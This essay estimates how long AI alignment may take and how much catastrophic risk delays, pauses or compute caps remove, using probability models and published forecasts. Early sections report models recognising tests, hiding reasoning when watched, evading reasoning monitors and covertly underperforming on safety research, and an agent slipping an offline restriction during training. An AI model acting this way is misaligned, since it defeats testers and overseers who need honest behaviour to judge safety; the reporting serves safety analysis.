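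People noticed all of these failures, but Kokotajlo expects alignment to take a long time mainly because the worst ones may stay hidden. A capable system that has the wrong goals and understands its situation might realise that its developers would change it if they knew, and hide those goals until it no longer had to. Developers could not then improve the system by trial and error, because they would not know what had gone wrong.

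Concealment would also weaken the statistical evidence from testing. A tester who runs 3,000 varied trials and sees no failures can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, if the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the trials. If the model recognises half of the trials as tests and takes special care in those, only the other 1,500 count, and the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below one in 500. If it recognises every trial, the tester learns nothing about how it behaves elsewhere, however many trials they run.

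The example of one half is close to a real case. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised tests without saying so, so nobody can say how many of the trials are valid.

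A model can know it is being tested without having bad intentions. None of these models is a superintelligence, so the faults that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 do not show that a superintelligence would have them. Finding no faults would not have shown that a superintelligence was safe either, because it would be better than these models at hiding faults from testers.

Even a visible failure has to be noticed soon enough to stop it. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got round the restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, Mint reports. The delay did no great harm in 2026, but a system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do more than ten days' worth of human thinking in that time.

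### How often does the work start again?

Today's methods may not be the ones that produce superintelligence. Kokotajlo expects there might be several fundamental changes of method on the way, each with many training runs and adjustments. At several points developers may need to stop, reassess, and perhaps retrain a system with a different design. If there were five stops of four months each, alignment would add 20 months to the schedule.

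He also expects safety to make AI more expensive to build, just as seat belts and airbags make a car more expensive. It may also make AI take longer to build. If a safer way of training needs 20% more computing power, a six-month training run will take more than seven months on the same chips. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

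A new method can also make alignment easier. The switch from trial and error to learning from human writing gave models a grasp of human values that leading researchers in 2019 were not sure anyone could teach them. Someone working on that difficulty then may have wasted a few years, but the field gained. So the number of future changes in method matters less than whether the most important problems remain afterward. Scher and colleagues expect the worst problems to appear only in very capable systems, when people may no longer be able to recover from a failure. If so, much of the work can't begin until late.

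### In sequence or in parallel

The March 2025 essay *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that must be done one step at a time. The answer affects how much adding researchers could speed up the work. A hundred people can test a hundred separate models at once, but if each idea depends on the result of the one before, 99 of them have to wait.

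Imagine that alignment would take today's researchers 30 years. If S of those years consist of steps that must follow one another, and the remaining P years of work can be divided freely, a field n times as large would need

S + P/n

years. With different values of S, the 30 years become:

| Years that must be done in sequence | Field 10 times as large | Field 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 years | About 4 months |
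| 3 | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 12 years | 10.2 years |
| 30 | 30 years | 30 years |

More money and researchers can replace a delay in the top row, but they don't help in the bottom one. Most research probably falls somewhere in between, and nobody has measured where alignment falls. If even a third of the work has to be done in sequence, growing the field from ten to a hundred times its present size saves less than two years.

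AIs doing the research would change this calculation because they could be faster than human researchers as well as more numerous. But faster thinking does not shorten a training run or an experiment that has to wait for one. If the ten years of sequential work were eight years of thinking and two of waiting for experiments, thinking a hundred times faster would cut the eight years to about a month but leave the two years unchanged. Something like this may be why Kokotajlo still allows a few years even with a billion fast researchers, since a shortage of labour could hardly be the reason.

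### Can people trust AI with the research?

Kokotajlo's estimate of a few years also assumes that the AIs doing the research are aligned and honest. This seems circular, because people would need aligned AI to learn how to align AI. The usual proposal is to start with systems of about human ability, which should be easier to align and check than a superintelligence, and have them help with the next step. Kokotajlo thinks this would probably work. It wouldn't help if the first systems were already good at hiding what they do.

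One discouraging sign came in November 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had quietly done less work on tasks presented as safety research than on otherwise matched tasks. However, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* also quotes a researcher who says there is no evidence that the model did so strategically.

AIs doing alignment research would make mistakes even if they were honest, so somebody would have to check their work. If people can check a result in a twentieth of the time they would need to produce it, AI can speed up the research at most twentyfold, however fast the AI works. Thirty years of work would then take at least a year and a half. People could have AI do the checking too, and Christiano expects they will have to. According to BetaKit, he thinks large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow,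 which would leave them relying on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems that may be able to obscure what they are doing.

### Choosing between the answers

Comparing the beliefs behind each answer is more useful than averaging the answers, since a single "never" makes the average infinite. Someone who expects tests to reveal the serious failures, and AI to do most of the research honestly, can reasonably expect alignment to take months or a couple of years. Someone who expects serious failures to stay hidden has little reason to trust AI with the research, and will expect alignment to take a decade or more because people would have to do most of the work.

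In 2026, OpenAI could not get its own model to stay within its instructions in time for a planned release. This is clear evidence against the view that alignment needs no further work, but much weaker evidence about whether that work would take two years or thirty. Anyone judging a delay should therefore give some weight to the whole range of answers, including those they find unlikely.

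## How much risk does a given delay remove?

Someone who gives weight to several answers about the required time can still work out what a delay is worth. Let F(t) be the probability that the required time is at most t years. If AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe arrives in T years, F(T) is the chance that alignment will be good enough by then. A delay of d years moves the arrival to T + d, so it raises the chance of being ready by

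F(T + d) − F(T).

The risk a delay removes is the probability that researchers solve alignment during the delay. Suppose someone thinks alignment has a 30% chance of being solved within two years and a 39% chance within three. If AI is due in two years, they should expect a one-year delay to raise the chance of solving it in time by nine percentage points.

The calculation assumes that research continues at the same pace during the delay, and that people avoid a catastrophe if they are ready and suffer one if they are not. Neither assumption is quite true, but they make it easier to compare delays of different lengths before adding the complications.

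### Four possible problems

In this example, powerful AI is due in two years. Alignment could be any of four kinds of problem, and nobody knows which. All the numbers are illustrative.

Perhaps half a year of work is enough. Developers would then be ready well before the AI arrived, and a delay would add nothing.

Or the work could take anything from half a year to fifty years, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Every doubling counts the same on such a scale, so the work is as likely to take between one and two years as between ten and twenty. The chance of finishing within t years is

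F(t) = log(t/0.5) / log(50/0.5),

which comes to 30% for two years, 39% for three and 57% for seven.

Alignment might instead take about twenty years. If the time needed is normally distributed with a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 3, it has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between 17 and 23 years. A five-year delay gives researchers only seven years in total, which is almost certainly too few, but a twenty-year delay gives them 22.

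Finally, alignment may be impossible, in which case no delay helps.

Someone who can't tell these apart might give them probabilities of 25%, 40%, 25% and 10%. The table shows how many percentage points each delay adds to the chance of being ready:

| Delay | Half a year is enough (25%) | Anything from 0.5 to 50 years (40%) | About 20 years (25%) | Impossible (10%) | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
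| 1 year | 0 | 9 | Almost 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 0 | 27 | Almost 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 20 years | 0 | 52 | 75 | 0 | 40 |

Without a delay, this person would give humanity a 37% chance of being ready. A one-year delay would raise that to a little over 40%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that 3.5-point increase would save about 280 million lives on average. A two-week delay, the length of OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, would add about a sixth of a point, but only if it postponed powerful AI by the full two weeks.

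Nearly all the benefit of a one-year or five-year delay comes from the possibility that the work takes a middling amount of time. An optimist might give the four cases probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, while a pessimist gives them 5%, 25%, 50% and 20%. The optimist then thinks humanity has about a two-thirds chance of being ready in two years, and the pessimist thinks it has about a one-in-eight chance. Both should still expect a one-year delay to add about 2 percentage points to the chance of being ready, and a five-year delay about 7, because both give the middling case a 25% chance. A twenty-year delay adds about 20 points by the optimist's estimate and 50 by the pessimist's.

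Later years of delay can also be worth more than earlier ones. With the original probabilities, the first five years add 11 points and the next five add only about 5, but the last five years of a twenty-year delay add 17, because the twenty-year problem is likely to be solved then. A treaty that lapsed after ten years would get about 16 of the 40 points. Governments that gave up at that stage because progress was disappointing could be stopping shortly before the most valuable years of the delay.

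A short delay is worthwhile only if alignment is neither very easy nor very hard, so people who think it is very hard should ask for a long delay instead.

### Why spread the probability over doublings?

There is an argument for something like the even spread from half a year to fifty years. In *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a lecture at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) presented simple models for deciding how much effort to put into a problem of unknown difficulty. His examples, given in a related essay, include nuclear fusion, the Goldbach conjecture and a concrete description of human values. He imagines that people solve each problem completely once they have spent a threshold amount of resources, D, on it, and not at all before then.

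He suggests a way to recognise real ignorance about D. For any number X, a person should give no more than a 30% chance to D lying between X and ten times X. Their beliefs, drawn on a logarithmic scale, must then form a wide, low hump, and a flat line is a crude but usable approximation to the middle of it. If x is the least effort that could plausibly be enough and y is the most that could plausibly be necessary, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

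log(z/x) / log(y/x).

This is the formula from the example, with resources in place of years. Each doubling of the total effort adds the same chance of success, so the returns to research are logarithmic. An extra unit of effort adds a tenth as much to the chance of success when people are already going to put in ten times as much effort.

The range in the example is too narrow to pass his test, since it puts a 50% chance on some tenfold ranges. To pass, the largest plausible time would have to be about 2,000 times the smallest. An extra year on a two-year timeline would then add about 5 percentage points instead of 9. On this model, the less anyone knows about how hard alignment is, the less valuable a short delay becomes, because more of the probability lies far from the deadline. People sometimes cite the same ignorance as a reason that a delay must be valuable.

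Failure also provides information. Suppose that after two years, powerful AI is about to arrive and alignment is still unsolved. The person in the example can rule out the half-year problem, and should raise the chance that alignment is impossible from 10% to about 16%. But a further year would add 5.6 points to the chance of success, compared with 3.5 when they started, because they now know that alignment hasn't already been solved. As Cotton-Barratt notes, this kind of update works only if people would have recognised success.

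### A field with many problems

Alignment may be many problems rather than one. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields, proposing a "law of logarithmic returns" that is a law only in the loose sense that Moore's law is. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a field whose problems range from easy to thousands of times harder, with about as many at each level of difficulty. If the harder problems are no more useful to solve on average, and people solve the easy ones first, each doubling of total effort solves another batch of about the same value.

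The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached a similar law in 1978 by observing that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt adds that approvals of new drugs in the United States have also risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing spending.

How much risk a later year of delay removes depends on how fast alignment research is growing. In the example's middle case, one added year removes 9 points of risk if AI is two years away, but only 2 if it is ten years away. Those figures assume that research continues at a constant pace. If the total work on alignment doubled every two years, one added year would remove about 7.5 points on either timeline, as long as the total stayed within the plausible range. Delaying AI that is still a decade away is therefore much more attractive if the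 field is growing quickly.

### Where the argument fails

Some tasks have a part that nobody can shorten. If alignment needed at least five years of routine testing, adding three years to a two-year timeline would not reduce the risk. Cotton-Barratt also describes the reverse case, where people know a slow method that works but are unsure whether a faster one exists. Much of the probability of solving the problem then falls around the time the slow method takes. The twenty-year problem looks like this, and so would a plan to raise and train more intelligent researchers, if it were sure to work.

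The law for whole fields fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. Researchers might solve ninety problems out of a hundred and remain in as much danger as before because the one that matters is among the last ten. In that case, Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the single-threshold model. Someone who thinks the central difficulty is that a superintelligence could hide its goals should probably use that model.

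He also warns that the approximation is poor at the beginning and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. If alignment is a young field, and if the number of first-rate contributors is a fair measure of progress, extra work could achieve more than the logarithmic model implies.

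Counting years from today creates another difficulty for the formula, because it leaves out the work researchers have already done. Suppose past work equals three years at the current pace, and the total needed could be anything from 3 to 53 years. One year of delay would then raise the work done from five years to six, an increase of a fifth. Counting only future work, the same delay would raise it from two years to three, an increase of a half. In the middle case, the delay would add about 6 points, compared with 9 if past work were ignored.

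None of this applies if alignment is impossible, because a logarithmic model assumes that enough effort will succeed. The example therefore includes impossibility as a separate case.

### An uncertain arrival date

The estimates so far assume a fixed arrival date for AI, but nobody knows that date either. We should therefore work out the gain from a delay for each possible date and average the gains, because using the average date gives the wrong answer. In the middle case, one added year is worth 15 points if AI is one year away and 2 if it is ten years away. Someone who thinks these equally likely should value the year at between 8 and 9 points. Using the average date of five and a half years would give less than 4.

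An extra year to prepare matters most when there are few others. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applied this idea to safety research. It compared extra work on early AI, arriving within 20 years of the paper, with extra work on late AI, arriving 20 to 70 years after it. The median guesses of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra hour on the early problem was worth about three times as much, even though early AI was much less likely.

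The result depends heavily on guesses about total work, which ranged from 1.4 times as much to 30 times. Cotton-Barratt says that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion. He also tried a model in which research attracts more researchers, and it made the late problem about one and a half times as valuable. The direction of the result is worth taking seriously when judging a delay, but its size is unreliable. Even a modest chance that AI arrives next year can account for much of the value of postponing it.

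### When the pace changes

If research goes r times as fast during the delay as it did before, the gain becomes

F(T + rd) − F(T).

A five-year delay in the combined example adds 7 points instead of 11 at half the pace, and nearly 16 at twice the pace.

The years a delay adds may be more useful than average because they come at the end, when researchers have the best view of the danger. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a July 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord compares people who prepare for distant dangers to the nearsighted. They may work on the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or spend years on something that later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

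But Ord thought some work should start early, because some research has to pass through a long series of stages and because recruiting people early can greatly increase the work done later. He was less certain of the first reason, since examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough.

### When being ready does not settle the outcome

People could have a good method of alignment and still suffer a catastrophe because a careless developer did not use it. They could also be unprepared and lucky, if the first superintelligence happened to have harmless goals. Let a be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when people are ready, and b the chance when they are not. As long as the delay changes neither, it lowers the risk by

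(a − b) × [F(T + d) − F(T)].

If a is 90% and b is 50%, again only as illustrations, a five-year delay removes a little over 4 percentage points of risk instead of 11, and a twenty-year delay removes about 16 instead of 40. Someone who thinks an unprepared world is more likely to be saved by luck should therefore give up less for time to prepare.

A delay could also change a, the chance that readiness prevents a catastrophe. If careless developers caught up over the five years and a fell from 90% to 80%, the delay would raise the risk very slightly instead of lowering it. An official assessing whether a five-year slowdown would help needs to consider this possible drop as carefully as the research.

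The formula also leaves out dangers other than AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if AI is a large part of that risk, and to increase it if other dangers are larger.

### What forecasters expect from longer delays

Few people publish their own F(t), but some have published estimates of the risk under plans that allow different amounts of time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, arranges five plans by how much political will they need. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. Plan C has only the leading company's lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company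 works on safety with limited computing power and almost no extra time. In Plan E, hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk.

Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, according to an abstract of the essay. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers of the danger, reports his estimate for Plan D as about 45%. It describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

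By Greenblatt's figures, moving from Plan E to Plan D removes 30 points of risk with hardly any delay, because a few people use the existing time well. That is nearly as much as the 38 points removed by moving from Plan D to Plan A, and the ten-year delay accounts for only part of those 38. A world with Plan A also has an enforced treaty and governments that take the risk seriously, which would make AI safer even if it arrived on the original date.

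Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. According to the same essay, his 2026 estimates are about 19% for Plan A and still about 45% for Plan D, a difference of 26 points. By then he had helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the detailed version of Plan A, which postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The illustrative probabilities from the four-problem example give a much smaller benefit. With AI four years away, a ten-year delay adds only about 11 points. Faster research could explain the difference. If researchers worked 1.6 times as fast during the delay, perhaps with the help of AI, they would do sixteen years of work in ten. They would then have time to solve the twenty-year problem, and the gain would rise to about 26 points. Greenblatt may also think that alignment is easier than the example assumes, or that the treaty itself provides much of the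 benefit.

Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. Rodriguez and Cox report that he compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he considers every alternative worse. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If he counts such a revolt as a total catastrophe, he seems to expect the plan to remove at least 35 percentage points of risk.

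The AI Futures Project's draft roadmap for Plan C assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* quotes the roadmap's warning that takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome". If that means a risk above 50%, it is higher than Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D, even though people in Plan D have less time and take less care. The AI Futures Project calls the roadmap a very rough draft and hedges the warning with "arguably", but forecasters who had measured these risks would not be that uncertain.

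Others doubt that even a ten-year delay would remove much risk. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* sums up one objection as "There aren't enough worlds where this turns losses into wins", meaning that F(T + d) − F(T) is small. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who use AI to work on alignment to converge on wrong answers. If he is right, extra years could make people more confident without making them safer. He still sees some hope in the plan, because attempting it might produce evidence that convinces governments to shut development down completely. Many other critics see little danger for a delay to remove because they think superintelligence is not coming soon.

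### Why these are opinions

Nobody has followed any of these plans through to the arrival of superintelligence, so there are no results to calculate a failure rate from. There will never be many, because the world can follow only one course. If it follows Plan D and survives, that will be little evidence of whether 45% was the right figure, and no evidence of whether Plan A's risk would have been 7% or 19%.

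Greenblatt has a good record as a forecaster. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to predict AI developments in 2025. But people could check those predictions within about a year. Doing well at them is some evidence of good judgement about AI, and much weaker evidence that he can tell how a treaty would change the chance of a takeover in 2040.

His estimate for Plan A rose by 12 points in less than a year, although no government had tried the plan. That change is larger than the whole benefit of a five-year delay in the example. His figure is close to Kokotajlo's, but their agreement doesn't add much evidence because they worked on the same scenario and probably share many assumptions.

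Even with better forecasting, comparing Plan A with Plan D would also fail to isolate the effect of delay, because countries that managed to agree on Plan A would probably be more careful than countries that did not. A funder who wants to know how much risk the delay itself removes should ask a forecaster to imagine the same governments, companies and safety rules in both cases, with AI arriving in 2030 in one and 2040 in the other.

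## When should the delay come, and what must be done with it?

If governments had stopped the world's chip factories for a year in 2003, AI might have arrived several months later, but safety research would have gained almost nothing. Researchers then had nothing like today's models to study, and very few worked on alignment. In 2027, they could spend an extra year studying models that can already recognise when they are being tested, and could use those models to do some of the research.

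The best time for the delay depends on whether safety research becomes more useful faster than waiting becomes more dangerous. Research might be most useful if the delay came when AI was as advanced as possible, but researchers would then have to work alongside a system that might escape, and they could easily start too late.

### The case for a late delay

In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project applies this reasoning to the last months before superintelligence. The group cares most about slowing down late in the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. It reasons that going too fast is more dangerous then, and that smarter AI systems can help with alignment and with governing AI. If those systems let researchers do four times as much work, a one-month slowdown late in the process is worth four months early on.

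In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) separates building a system from releasing it. His simpler models have a single launch date, but his multiphase model allows pauses at different stages. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

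The pause comes after the system exists because safety research should then become more productive. Researchers can study the system directly instead of guessing its behavior from weaker predecessors, and they can use it as an assistant. Suppose the risk is 40%, and that work on predecessors halves it every ten months while work on the system itself halves it every two. A one-year pause before the system exists would lower the risk to about 17%, while a six-month pause afterwards would lower it to 5%. Extending the later pause by another six months would remove only about four more points, so a late pause might be brief.

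Bostrom prefers speed in the first stage partly because he considers only people alive today, many of whom will die if powerful AI takes long to arrive. Someone who gives more weight to future generations has less reason to hurry towards powerful AI, but just as much reason to pause once it arrives. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

A system can cause a catastrophe before it is released. The OpenAI agent that got around its restrictions in September 2026 was still in training when it reached a public chatbot. Developers can limit what an untrusted system is able to do while they study it, but this only reduces the danger of waiting. A late pause also requires the most self-control from a developer, because the system is finished and a fortune depends on releasing it.

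### Two kinds of danger

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare what people learn by waiting with the danger they face in the meantime. The model starts when AI has fully automated software engineering (the "Automated Coder" milestone) and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, getting from one to the other takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and says that the scenario's numbers show what the group's judgements imply and are not estimates.

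An AI company in the model divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Its total compute doubles every six months. More capable AI also speeds up research, so progress is slow at first and very fast at the end.

Danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan compares state hazard to the danger of each day climbers spend high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch they climb. Slower climbers still have to cover every stretch, and they spend more days at altitude.

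Safety research reduces both. The danger in any month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to S halves the danger. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.386.

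Slowing down without learning anything can therefore raise the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's examples, a rule cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute, so development takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with each dangerous model for longer.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project guessed that if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40%. Gan attributes the whole reduction to a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in compute, and calculates that a month of safety research at its usual share would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

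This turns one group's guess into a monthly rate but doesn't test it. The group had in mind a system of assessors that would slow companies when the danger was greatest and push them towards safer designs. Gan instead treats the system as an early pause, and so assumes some of the value that early pauses then have in the model.

### What a month is worth

A short pause saves cumulative hazard at a monthly rate of

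m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge that a month of the pause produces, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the monthly danger of standing still. At the start of the journey, with safety research at its usual share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. A month's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

If the company moves its capability-research compute into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, the saving rises to 0.255, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 68%. If all the compute serves customers, the company still learns at half the usual speed by watching its models in use. Gan's formula puts the saving from that pause at about 0.06, so the same month can be worth about four times as much if the compute goes into safety research instead.

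| Use of compute during the pause | Cumulative hazard saved by a month at the start | When a pause starts to add danger |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research moves to safety research | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Everything serves customers | About 0.06 | Month 14.8 |

A pause is worth less later because the current model is more dangerous by then and the company has already taken some of the steps that new knowledge could have made safer. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. By the end, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so a company that paused there for a month would run a risk of more than 40%, even while learning. On these figures, Bostrom's pause before deployment could work only if a system the company holds back is far less dangerous than one in general use.

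The size of the reduction in risk depends heavily on the assumed 75% risk at full speed. If that risk were 10% and safety research were just as productive, a month's delay at the start would lower it by a little under one percentage point instead of three.

"Early" in this model is also quite late by the calendar. In August 2026, AI Futures Project members' median forecasts for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. Gan's result supports pausing around that milestone rather than a year or more after it. It doesn't support a pause in 2003, and it provides little evidence about one that ends before such a system exists.

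### Learning first

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both danger and delay. The limit on delay is 12 months, about how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American developers stopped. The limit on danger is 4.92% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

A company can keep both promises in one way by doing safety research first and then following its normal course of development. For a year, it puts all its compute into safety research and makes no advance in capability. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can follow the normal course with 12.5% of the total instead of 50% and put the rest into safety research. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late, and the company learns at close to the maximum rate throughout.

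In the fitted scenario, this policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The chance rises to 8% if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in that scenario, which is the lowest productivity at which the policy stays within the limit on danger. Gan calls such a minimum a productivity bound. Under the policy, however, customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies would survive. A cheaper version, with seven and a half months of learning and more compute for customers afterwards, leaves about an 8% chance in the fitted scenario.

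No policy can keep both promises if research productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, or 17.2 months in total. The journey may take no more than 30 months, which gives the threshold of 17.2/30, or 0.57.

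A legislator who promises both "no more than a year's delay" and "no more than this much danger" is therefore also predicting how productive safety research will be. If the research turns out half as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, the legislator will have to break one of the promises. Measuring how much a month of safety research reduces danger would be a good use of the first months of any delay.

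### What makes a later pause better

Research may become more productive as models improve, and early lessons may stop applying to later models. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause during which capability-research compute goes to safety research:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk removed by starting at once | Risk removed by starting in the best month |
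|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Better research does not by itself justify starting the pause later here, because a year's pause at the start already removes almost nine tenths of the later danger, leaving little for a better pause to remove. A pause of a month or two would leave more of that danger, so rising research productivity could matter more to a government that can get only a short pause.

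Waiting helps in the last row because knowledge gained early has lost much of its value by the time the most dangerous models arrive. This is close to Bostrom's view that researchers can learn things from the system itself that they couldn't learn from its predecessors. Kokotajlo expects several fundamental changes of method before superintelligence. If each of them made most earlier lessons useless, early knowledge would keep less than half its value, and the best date would probably be later still.

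Gan's model also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top human experts, perhaps because such a system can help align its successors. If the danger continues, a late delay becomes more valuable, because what researchers learn during it protects everyone afterwards. Many people who worry about superintelligence would reject Gan's assumption, so it would be a serious mistake to treat the case for an early pause as proven.

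Even in the row where waiting is best, starting at once loses only about three points, while starting after about month 16 is worse than not pausing at all. Someone unsure where they are on the path should therefore prefer starting too early to starting too late, and people have been unsure. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 15–30% in 2026, far less than METR later found at Anthropic.

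Plans that wait for a trigger may take effect too late or not at all. The think tank IFP proposes an "if-then" rule, under which companies would move resources out of automated AI research once it passed a risk threshold, and into spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. Companies would give up nothing if the danger never appeared, but somebody has to notice the threshold in time. The AI Futures Project warns that a government waiting for the Automated Coder might change its mind, or that people might not all agree the milestone had been reached until AI had already passed more dangerous ones.

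In August, some members of the group thought that slowing development aggressively straight away was clearly good and others thought it neutral or weakly good, but all wanted to start with a moderate slowdown to gain experience. By November, Lifland was calling on the leading companies to begin as soon as possible (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, 2026).

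### Moving compute to other work

A week later, the group published its most concrete proposal for doing so, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). AI companies would publish how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and the companies would then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

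One rough estimate is that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's formula gives a similar answer. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, cutting the share from 64% to 15% halves the speed, and 18 months of research takes about nine months longer.

Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to adopt a more durable policy, such as Plan A or the long halt that MIRI proposes. The year would therefore be worth a lot if it led to a treaty, and much less if it only gave researchers more time. A funder who supports the cap for this reason should also ask who is preparing the negotiations.

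A company would rather sell the compute freed by a cap than use it for safety research, and Gan's figures suggest that researchers learn least from a pause when that compute goes to customers. The group's August proposal therefore reserved a minimum share of compute for safety research, for example 25%, with 70% for customers. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and, by publishing, share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start the minimum at about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

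Companies could also cheat. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to hide or misclassify work. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, one with a 15% cap could be using 21%, and its research would go almost a fifth faster than the rule intends.

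Another option is to require companies to use only older models for their own research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. It also has little effect if AI isn't speeding up research much, so people who doubt that AI will do so have less reason to object. But most of the slowdown comes late. In Gan's scenario, a 21-month lag raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends the extra time operating its most dangerous models.

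In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo of the AI Futures Project think caps are about as good as lags or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, because a cap slows development immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run. They think the choice is close enough that political feasibility should decide it.

### How Plan A would use a decade

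Plan A is the most detailed account of what people might do with a long delay. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction.

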